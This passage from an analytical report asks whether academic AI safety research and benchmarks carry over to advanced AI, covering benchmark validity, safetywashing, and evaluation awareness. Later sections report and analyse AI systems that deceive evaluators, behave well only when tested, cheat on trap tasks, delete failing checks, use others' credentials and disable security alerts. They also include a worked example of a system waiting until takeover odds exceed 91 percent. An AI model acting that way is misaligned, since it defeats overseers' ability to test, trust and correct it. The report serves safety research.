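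The story about Carol has a similar weakness. Wentworth says that a person who is avoiding a hard problem will always find a justification, and will soon find another if someone argues her out of the first. That may be true of some people. But a researcher with a sound reason for working on the easier problem would also give it when asked, and Wentworth gives no way to tell the two apart. That would require judging their reasons on the merits, which he chose not to do in this post.

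### Wind tunnels and gridworlds

Nearly all research simplifies something, so a research problem can't be faulted just for being easier than the real one. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued for studying microcosms, their word for simpler problems that resemble a larger one closely enough for the lessons to carry over. For example, someone designing an aerodynamic racing bicycle might first test it in a wind tunnel, where conditions are simpler than on a road but similar enough to be informative. Hendrycks and Woodside think machine learning progresses mainly by turning distant goals into microcosms that many people can work on and use to measure their progress. They add that some simplified problems leave out too much to represent the real one. They mention some gridworlds, in which a program learns to move around a small grid of squares.

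They also cite a success from machine learning, the large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. Methods that classified these photographs well also did well on many other visual tasks, and some design features that researchers worked out on photographs later improved models of text and speech. This is good evidence that microcosms exist. It is less help to someone choosing a problem today, because researchers learned how widely ImageNet's lessons applied by trying them on other tasks, and nobody can yet try a safety method on advanced AI.

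The wind tunnel is a better guide because engineers can explain in advance why it should work. The force of air on a bicycle depends on their relative speed, so it doesn't matter which one is moving. Engineers can also say what the tunnel leaves out, such as corners and the rider's fatigue. A researcher who proposes a microcosm should likewise be able to say what makes the real problem hard and show that the same thing makes the small problem hard.

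Researchers can check whether a simplified problem keeps the relevant difficulty by testing a method that everyone expects to fail on advanced AI. If that method does well on the simplified problem, the simplification has probably removed the difficulty. Where the difficulty comes in degrees, researchers can also increase it gradually and see whether the best method stays the best.

This test can't settle a dispute between people who disagree about what the difficulty is. If the difficulty is a sudden change of the kind Soares expects, probably no experiment on present systems contains it, so every proposed microcosm fails the test. Theoretical work can't be accused of using the wrong experiment, but it also has no experiment that would expose its mistakes. The test is more useful to people who think the difficulty is something more specific, and applying it to Alice's and Bob's problems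 gives a less clear-cut answer than Wentworth's.

### Trying the test on debate and ELK

Debate is meant for cases where the judge knows less than the debaters. An experimenter can easily create such a case by letting two models read a long story, hiding it from the judge, and having the models argue about what happens in it. The experimenter can then compare debate with a method that should fail, in which a single model argues for a randomly chosen answer. If judges do as well with the single model as with debate, the questions are too easy for the experiment to be very informative. If debate does better, the experimenter can test whether the advantage lasts with longer stories and weaker judges.

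So Bob's problem can preserve a real difficulty, and his experiments can produce results that count against his method. But the judge in this experiment lacks only information, and she could follow every argument if she had the story. A person judging advanced AI might have all the evidence and still not understand it. A closer imitation would have people who know no physics judge a dispute between physicists, with every document available. Two advanced debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge, which the debaters in the story experiment have no reason to do. Success with hidden stories would therefore support using debate when the judge lacks information, but leave open whether debate works when the judge can't understand the evidence or the debaters collude.

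ELK is Wentworth's example of a hard problem, but researchers can easily build a version without the difficulty. Suppose a model guards a vault, and researchers train it to answer questions about the vault, marking its answers against camera footage. The model could learn to report what it knows about the vault or what a person watching the footage would believe. Both earn full marks as long as the camera is accurate, but they give different answers if a thief puts a photograph of the full vault in front of the lens. An experimenter who assumes that the camera is always accurate will never test such a case. Like Carol, she has assumed away the difficulty, so a high score would not show whether her method solves ELK.

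She could instead fool the camera in some of the cases and install a second camera, whose footage she keeps out of the training and away from the people who mark the answers. This restores the difficulty because the marks are wrong in exactly the cases that matter, but she can still use the second camera to find out afterwards which answers were true. A model that merely repeats what viewers would believe will fail this test, as it should.

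Using the second camera to choose a method is risky, because nobody will have one when the problem is real. If she tries twenty worthless methods, each with a 5 percent chance of agreeing with the second camera by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look like a success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Even if some of the methods have merit, choosing among them by their scores uses feedback that researchers are supposed to do without in ELK. To keep the problem hard, she has to settle on a method first and look at the second camera once. That rule is difficult to keep when the vault becomes a public benchmark, because every group can see the best score, adjust its method and try again.

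## What safety benchmarks measure

A researcher can run a safety experiment correctly and still learn little if the experiment has nothing to do with the danger that concerns her. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they can't measure intelligence or personality directly and have to rely on tests. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support claims about the trait it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI benchmarks.

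The measurement premise concerns construct validity, specifically whether today's scores can be treated as evidence about advanced AI. Nobody can compare those scores with the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

### Five invented models

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores that had one row for each model and one column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. A model's capability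 score is its total under those weights:

capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Here *B* is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

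The table below applies the method to five invented models, using two capability benchmarks and three safety benchmarks. In the last three columns, higher scores are safer.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Gives true answers | Refuses disguised requests | Lacks weapons knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 | 40 | −1.93 | 35 | 60 | 90 |
| W | 30 | 60 | −0.62 | 45 | 80 | 80 |
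| X | 50 | 50 | −0.50 | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| Y | 70 | 70 | 1.12 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Z | 80 | 80 | 1.93 | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| **Correlation with capability** | | | | **0.90** | **−0.10** | **−0.90** |

Two capability benchmarks that rise together always get equal weights, here 0.707 each. Model V's rescaled scores are −1.32 and −1.41, so its capability score is 0.707 × (−1.32 − 1.41) = −1.93. The models rank the same on true answers as on capability, except that W and X swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.90. A developer could truthfully announce that Z gives twice as many true answers as V, but anyone who knew the maths and reading scores could have predicted it.

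Ren and colleagues ran this analysis on 27 base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to answer users. The single capability score accounted for 78.3 percent of the variation in capability results among the base models and 70.8 percent among the chat models. For the 21 chat models whose training compute they could estimate, they also used this amount of computing power in place of the capability score and mostly got similar correlations.

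### Results by area

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.7 is therefore about as close to the capability benchmarks as they are to each other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low. These are their main results for chat models:

| Area | Scores that rise with capability | Scores that do not |
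|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench 0.79; Chatbot Arena 0.62 | |
| Ethics | ETHICS 0.82 | MACHIAVELLI −0.50 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | | −0.67 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA 0.81 | |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY 0.89; GPQA 0.78 | |
| Bias | BBQ, clear questions 0.77; Winogender 0.76 | Discrim-Eval 0.33; CrowS-Pairs 0.29; BBQ, ambiguous questions −0.37 |
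| Calibration | Brier score 0.96 | RMS calibration error 0.20 |
| Robustness to attack | ANLI 0.82; AdvGLUE 0.66 | Three kinds of jailbreak −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Misuse | | WMDP −0.81 to −0.88 |

(For calibration, the comparison is with accuracy on a test of general knowledge instead of the capability score.)

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A benchmark's area is a poor predictor of whether it does. In ethics, for example, the ETHICS benchmark tests whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, and more capable models do better on it. MACHIAVELLI records what a model does in text adventure games where it can gain by doing harm, and more capable models did no better on that benchmark.

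Whether a calibration benchmark also rewards accuracy depends on its formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds a penalty for poor calibration to a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one model gives every answer 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model gives every answer 95 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, so it is overconfident, but its Brier score is 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09. The overconfident model scores better because it is more accurate. RMS calibration error leaves out the penalty for uncertainty, so it ranks the first model higher.

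With only 26 models, correlations near the 0.4 line are imprecise. If the models were independent, the 0.33 for Discrim-Eval would be compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.65. Many of the models come from the same few families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The correlations around 0.8 are much more reliable. "Around half" is a fair summary, but a different set of models could move several benchmarks across the 0.4 line.

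### When scores fall as models improve

A negative correlation means that more capable models get worse safety scores, but the reason differs from one benchmark to another.

WMDP consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security whose answers could help someone build a weapon or attack a network. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores, so a model counts as safer if it answers fewer questions correctly. A strong negative correlation with general capability was nearly inevitable, since a small model that knows little in general also knows little about weapons. The danger does grow with capability, but the small model scores high because of its ignorance, and its score does not show whether it would help an attacker if it could.

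The result for sycophancy is more informative, because a model needs no special knowledge to agree with its user. More capable models agreed more often, and the correlation was almost the same among base models (−0.66). Sycophancy therefore seems to get worse with scale unless someone corrects it. The results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, suggest the same but more weakly.

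*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, advises safety researchers to concentrate on problems with low or negative correlations, because companies will solve the others as they make models more capable. This advice is attractive for an academic with four GPUs. She can't compete with companies at making models more truthful by making them larger, but she may be able to find out why models flatter people.

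### Redundant benchmarks and irrelevant ones

A safety benchmark is redundant if its scores would rise anyway as models become more capable. A separate fault is measuring something that will not matter for advanced AI, which makes the benchmark irrelevant to this report's question.

A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can show only whether the benchmark is redundant. A benchmark that gave each model one point for every vowel in its name would probably have a correlation close to zero, so it would pass this test easily. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is not a sign of quality. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used measure of general ability. This is good evidence that the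 benchmark is not redundant, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark's scenarios resemble the situations in which an advanced system would be dangerous.

The worry about academic safety research depends mainly on benchmarks being irrelevant to advanced AI. If a benchmark is merely redundant because it tracks general capability, a method that wins on it may still work on advanced AI but be unnecessary. The finding that around half of safety benchmarks follow capability is strong evidence that researchers can pass off capability gains as safety gains, but much weaker evidence that the winning methods will fail. People who cite it to argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing often need to show that those methods will fail, but the finding mainly supports the claim about mislabeled capability gains.

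Some benchmarks may track capability and also fail to measure safe behaviour. A model would get full marks on ETHICS if it recognised every wrong act described there, even if it would commit them all when it gained by doing so. Because ETHICS tests moral knowledge, scores rise with capability but reveal little about conduct. A footnote in the post makes the general point that a benchmark may correlate highly with capability because it fails to capture how safety and capability could diverge.

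### What a correlation across models leaves out

A property that improves with capability is still worth having. Ren and colleagues would agree, since their complaint is about credit and the use of scarce research effort. The post goes further, saying the ideal training method would make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. If every developer adopted such a method, the relevant benchmarks would correlate more strongly with capability. They would then look redundant to anyone who saw only the correlations, even though the method was a great success.

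Correlation also measures the order of scores and ignores the size of the differences between them. If five models, in order of capability, score 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 percent on a safety benchmark, the correlation is 1, the same as if they scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. In the first case scale hardly helps, and safety research might achieve far more. A reader of the post raised a version of this objection, and a co-author of the study agreed that targeted methods could then stand out despite the high correlation.

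A more damaging objection, for anyone judging academic work, is that a correlation across models is weak evidence about a particular method. Groups A and B, in the earlier example, tested their methods on school mathematics problems. GSM8K, one of Ren's twelve capability benchmarks, consists of such problems, so the groups' benchmark would be almost completely redundant. But if both groups started from the same model, the gap between 94 and 91 percent comes from their methods, not the model's size. Ren and colleagues accept this reasoning for the Brier score, which they think can isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

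They are harsher about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. They call many of its methods repackaged ways of improving general capability, largely because scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, correlate highly with general capability. The correlations don't establish this, because an oversight experiment on GPQA can measure something other than how many questions a model answers correctly on its own. It can measure whether a person who doesn't know the science gets more answers right with help, such as a debate, than without it. A larger model would score higher on its own, but it might make the person's task harder if it also argued more persuasively for wrong answers.

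Ren and colleagues' better reply is that researchers rarely follow the rule of holding the model fixed. They report that early work on recognising corrupted images used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later papers gradually returned to measures that did not. They also suggest that researchers describe capability work as safety work to attract grants. They offer no data on how often this happens, although the career pressures on academics make it plausible.

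Another reader of the post pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the training, rather than capability, might explain their higher scores. If developers began to remove weapons knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could turn positive without any change in the benchmark. A co-author replied that the correlations depend on which models are chosen and may not persist. The base models offer a partial check because they had not yet had the later training in which most safety work happens. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, still had a correlation of 0.70 among them, so later safety training is unlikely to explain most of that result.

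### A repeat with newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely outscored the typical one and four whose results depended on whether a model followed the required answer format, which left 48. Their chat models included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, open-weight models from spring 2024 that newer ones have long since overtaken. They repeated their analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, and report that their findings held for both groups.

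Desai and colleagues agree with Ren and colleagues on the main point. They found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label. The privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores fell as capability rose, as WMDP and sycophancy scores had in 2024. Following an earlier catalogue, Desai and colleagues classified TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark, not a safety benchmark.

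They also asked whether safety benchmarks agree with one another, which Ren and colleagues had not asked. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two requirements behind this question. Tests of the same thing should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different things should give results that differ more (discriminant validity). For example, two thermometers should agree with each other more than either agrees with a barometer.

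Many safety benchmarks did not meet the first requirement. Correlations among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks, and among benchmarks for spotting unsafe content varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. An academic whose method wins on one refusal benchmark therefore can't assume it would win on another today, let alone on a future system. Readers also can't easily tell whether the academic chose the benchmark before or after seeing the results.

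A benchmark's format, meaning how it collects and marks answers, explained part of the disagreement. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that a program matches against a key, and free answers that another model grades. In their statistical model, two benchmarks with the same format resembled each other more than two with the same subject, and the estimated effect of a shared format was about twice as large (0.275 against 0.138). For instance, a multiple-choice test of refusal, in which the model only picks the option labelled as a refusal, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like tests in which the model has to refuse an actual request.

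BBQ is meant to measure bias, but its scores may also reflect how well a model reasons. For instance, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may hold a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

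Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad, because they may measure separate faults. Bias against women in hiring, for example, may have no reason to occur together with bias against a dialect in moderation, and Desai and colleagues say that safety concepts may have many dimensions. If so, a single score for "bias" or "refusal" is still misleading, because a model's rank depends on which dimension the benchmark tests.

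### Reviews of 210 and 445 benchmarks

Other researchers have checked whether benchmarks are relevant by examining what they test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risk. They put 170 (81 percent) in the best-understood group, which uses fixed prompts to test for harms the designers had listed in advance. Another 33 search for new ways of triggering a familiar harm. Five deal with problems that machine-learning researchers know well but seldom treat as safety problems, such as a model's poor performance on data unlike its training data. Only two could reveal something that nobody had foreseen. One of these, a project in which language models wrote the test questions, is the source of the sycophancy test in Ren's study.

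How much this matters for advanced AI depends on which failures one expects. Someone worried about familiar harms on a larger scale, such as better help for people planning an attack, can reasonably build on the 170. But a fixed list of prompts will probably miss behaviour that no present system shows, and adding more prompts of the same kind won't help.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79 percent) rely mainly or only on the proportion of tests that a model passes. On such a measure, a model that fails 10 tests in 1,000 by making rude jokes gets the same score as one that fails 10 by giving usable instructions for a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those had a principled justification for their scale. Ignoring severity may be tolerable for present chatbots, where most failures are minor, but less so as models become able to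 do more damage.

A further 143 benchmarks (68 percent) give the model a single prompt and mark a single reply. Many dangers people associate with advanced AI involve systems that act over many steps, each of which may look harmless. A single exchange can't show such a pattern, and a model may also behave differently if it recognises the exchange as a test.

Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies of proxies. Researchers turn an abstract idea such as harmlessness into a set of prompts, then turn the replies into a number such as a refusal rate. Each step can lose part of the original idea. If a model's toxicity score falls by half, users may see half as much abuse, or the same amount in politer language, and few benchmarks test which. The review's evidence is also limited. Yu and colleagues count features of benchmarks that they consider weaknesses, but do not test whether benchmarks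 without those features predict harm any better. They also define AI safety broadly, as preventing or reducing harm from AI, so their sample includes many tests of toxicity and bias whose designers never offered them as tests for advanced AI.

Some of the same weaknesses are common outside safety. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, about 8 percent of which concerned alignment. Most papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. The review gives "harmlessness" as an example from alignment. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct validity). Two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

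Only 16 percent of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving them out matters more when the test is small. On 1,000 problems, the gap between group A's 94 percent and group B's 91 percent is about two and a half times its standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation. On 200 problems, the same gap would be only slightly larger than its standard error, and B might well score higher if the test were repeated. The field could then adopt the wrong method even for today's models.

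### Whether one test predicts another

A more direct way to test for relevance is to check whether a benchmark academics already use predicts behaviour that matters more. In their preprint *Safety, or Just Capability?*, independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this with benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

They found a flaw in one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, before making any predictions. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of flagged records that are actually unsafe. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe scores 2π/(1 + π). On R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower than that, although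 all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The AgentHarm benchmark gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. Among the 18 models with results on all three of the most widely completed benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored safest on AgentHarm but worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so weak models can look well behaved because they are incompetent, as they can on WMDP. A later, more capable version of the same model with the same inclinations would score worse.

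Wang and colleagues then compared the three benchmarks with three outside measures, after adjusting for how much each model knew. The first was success at ordinary retail tasks, which is not a measure of safety, and none of the benchmarks was significantly related to it. The second was whether a model would give in to jailbreaks, which AgentHarm predicted fairly well (a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models). This is reassuring but not surprising, since both tests measure whether a model goes along with a harmful request. The third used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information without being asked. This is closer to what people fear from advanced AI, but none of the benchmarks had a statistically significant relationship with it, and AgentHarm's correlation was only 0.13.

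If that result held up, it would be some of the best available evidence for the measurement premise, because it would mean that a model could score well on popular safety benchmarks and still blackmail people. But the researchers estimated that their test had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting a real relationship. Their other results show how unstable correlations from such small samples are. An apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models (a correlation of −0.64) vanished across 18 (0.02). More capable models at first seemed more likely to blackmail or leak, but the correlation between capability and safe behaviour shrank from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40.

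A larger study could also score older models from families such as Llama and Qwen on today's safety benchmarks and check whether the scores predict how their more capable successors behave in scenarios like these. This would test the measurement premise across a modest gap in capability, which is the closest anyone can come to testing it on advanced AI. The study would need to account for changes in how each company trains its models, since a successor may behave better because the company acted on the low score.

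## Why a method that works now might fail for a more capable system

Even if a benchmark measured today's behaviour perfectly, the winning method could be the wrong one for later systems, because a method's effect can depend on how capable the system is. We can write *s*(*c*) for the share of situations in which a system of capability *c*, trained with a given method, behaves as its developers intended. A benchmark compares methods at today's capability, *c*₀. The transfer premise, that winning methods fail for advanced AI, is about a much higher capability, *c*₁.

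Suppose method A from the earlier example (training on raters' approval) makes a system behave as intended 95 percent of the time at *c*₀ but 40 percent at *c*₁. With method B (the same training, plus a second model that points out possible mistakes), the figure is 80 percent at both. Choosing A for its 15-point lead on the benchmark means that advanced AI behaves as intended half as often as it would have with B.

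These numbers are invented, and the reversal depends on B as much as on A. If B also fell by 55 points, to 25 percent, both methods would fail, but the one with the higher benchmark score would still be better. Someone who argues that A will get worse therefore also needs a reason to expect that B will decline less.

It also matters how A gets from 95 to 40. The table shows three ways, over five steps in capability:

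| | Today | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Method A, steady fall | 95 | 84 | 73 | 62 | 51 | 40 |
| Method A, sudden fall | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 40 |
| Method A, hidden fall: real behaviour | 95 | 84 | 73 | 62 | 51 | 40 |
| Method A, hidden fall: test score | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If A's performance falls steadily, anyone who repeats the test at step 2 sees that B is ahead. If it falls suddenly, A scores higher on every test before the last one. If the fall is hidden, A scores higher on every test because the tests no longer detect its failures.

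### Two lists of reasons

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wishes that AI safety research were more like car safety research. Engineers crash a test car, and the result gives them a good idea of what would happen in a real crash. In Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog, he gives four reasons why a good test result for an AI system may be less reassuring. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, a call for grant applications from 2021, lists four ways in which training on human feedback could go wrong. Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote that part of the call. The two lists overlap a good deal:

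| What goes wrong | Karnofsky's problem | Open Philanthropy's failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| People can't judge the system's work | First contact (in part) | Inadequate human feedback |
| The system hides bad behaviour | Lance Armstrong | Deceiving human evaluators |
| The system behaves well until it has power | King Lear | Deceptive misgeneralization |
| A new situation brings out a wrong aim | King Lear (in part) | Competent misgeneralization |
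| The system has abilities that nobody has been able to study | Lab mice; first contact | |

### Work that people can't judge

Training on ratings removes the faults that raters notice. Suppose a model writes 100 faulty programs in every 1,000, and raters catch 80 of them. If training removed every kind of fault they catch, 20 faulty programs would remain. If the programs were so long that raters caught only 10 of the 100, 90 would remain. In both cases the raters would find nothing wrong after training, so a benchmark that relied on their judgement would show a perfect score.

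A training method can hide problems without anyone intending it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth compares this to a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the programs fail silently. Wentworth considers training on human ratings uniquely bad among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see. He expects this even with weak systems, because people consistently overlook some kinds of mistakes.

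Training still did some good in the numerical example, because it removed 80 faults from the short programs and 10 from the long ones. But it can lead to harm if people take the clean dashboard as proof that the programs work. They may then use the programs in a hospital or a power station, which they would not have done if they had known the model was faulty.

Method B is meant to prevent this. But Karnofsky's "first contact" problem, named after the difficulty of preparing to meet extraterrestrials, includes the possibility that AI systems coordinate so well that using one to supervise another is hopeless. If the two models in method B coordinated that well, B would fail too. B's steady 80 percent in the table is therefore an assumption that its supporters would have to defend.

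### Good behaviour that depends on being watched

Karnofsky imagines researchers who change how they train a system and then notice fewer deceptive acts. The system may have become less deceptive, or it may have become better at deceiving them or at working out when they would catch it. He names this problem after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had used banned drugs throughout his career. A count of detected offences would have ranked him above rivals who cheated less but hid it less well.

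In its call, Open Philanthropy distinguishes two kinds of deception by when the system misbehaves. A system that deceives its evaluators misbehaves subtly during training, so a careful enough evaluator could detect it. In deceptive misgeneralization, the system does nothing wrong during training, because good behaviour gives it the best chance of being released and then pursuing its real aims. The call quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that friendly and unfriendly systems both have reason to behave well in a test. Evaluators therefore can't use good behaviour to distinguish them.

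Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, who gave his kingdom to two daughters who flattered him until they had it. He also mentions Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company partly by testing cars on real roads, but nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real opportunity to take control.

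This problem could produce the sudden fall in the table. Suppose a system has an aim that its developers did not intend, and acts on it only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose also that failure would be ten times as bad for it as success would be good. If its chance of success is *p*, it acts only when *p* > 10(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 91 percent. Versions with a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance would all behave perfectly, but one with a 95 percent chance would act on the aim, even though the aim is the same and capability has risen no faster than before.

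This calculation assumes that the system judges its chances accurately. A system that overestimated them would act too early and fail, so systems with poor judgment might give developers a warning before more competent ones were built. The calculation also assumes that the system has a harmful aim. Tests might miss such an aim for the reasons given, but those reasons are not evidence that training usually produces one.

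### New situations and untested abilities

A system can also go wrong in a new situation without deceiving anyone, which Open Philanthropy calls competent misgeneralization. Suppose developers reward a model for writing code that passes a set of checks it has no permission to edit. They then cannot tell whether the model aims to write correct code or just to get the checks to pass. When a user later gives the model full access to a project, it deletes a check that its code fails. The model is as skilled as before, but it has learned an aim that its developers did not want.

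OpenAI has seen behaviour of roughly this kind. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on how OpenAI tests its models, the company's audits found models that had removed validation checks blocking their progress and used other people's credentials to finish tasks. In another case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent turned off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. The agent may simply have read the instruction too broadly, so this isn't clear evidence of a wrong aim. Either way, a test without security alerts would have missed the problem.

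The "lab mice" problem is that researchers may want to study abilities that no system has yet. Karnofsky wrote that few existing systems seemed to deceive their supervisors, and that researchers might not be able to train one to do so even if they tried. Like doctors who could experiment only on mice, they could learn a good deal, but only up to a point. He expected the problem to be temporary, but feared that by the time suitable systems existed, companies would be copying and improving them too quickly for anyone to study them properly.

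Wentworth adds that a test can miss a danger because nobody thought to look for it. In one of his examples, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that fits in a garage. The generator works, the person publishes the plans, and people realise only later that it can easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of whether it generates power would not have revealed this. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

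This kind of ignorance limits every method, including B, and giving academics new career incentives would not remove it. Observing how people use a system may still reveal some of these dangers.

### What newer models do in tests

Karnofsky's description of present systems is now out of date. Much of the new evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one OpenAI training run. By March 2026, such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese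 models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), the document behind Infobae's report, describes models' awareness of being tested as growing with each generation. More capable models more easily detect inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem to have been placed there to provoke them. A test that seemed realistic to one generation can therefore look artificial to the next, so a benchmark can lose its value as models improve, even if nobody changes a question.

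A study that OpenAI cites found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, the reverse of what people usually worry about. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

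The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain this. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

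If the guess causes the difference, a method could win this benchmark without making a model any safer. Suppose every attempt involves one guess or the other, and a new training method raises the share of correct guesses from 40 to 80 percent. The score would rise from about 38 to 54 percent (0.4 × 61.3 + 0.6 × 22.8, then 0.8 × 61.3 + 0.2 × 22.8). But the method might make no difference in real use, where models seldom think about tests.

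A result from November 2026 is closer to what people fear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that included a tempting shortcut as a trap. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs, and in 53 percent after peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the same line cut the rate from 34 to 7 percent.

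Across the whole set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice thought that it lied and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 did. If so, much of Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 came from recognising traps. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, tried the added line on a single task, and calls the findings very tentative. Because the findings compare two different models, they also don't show how two methods would differ on the same model.

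University researchers can study evaluation awareness in open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 such models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.07.

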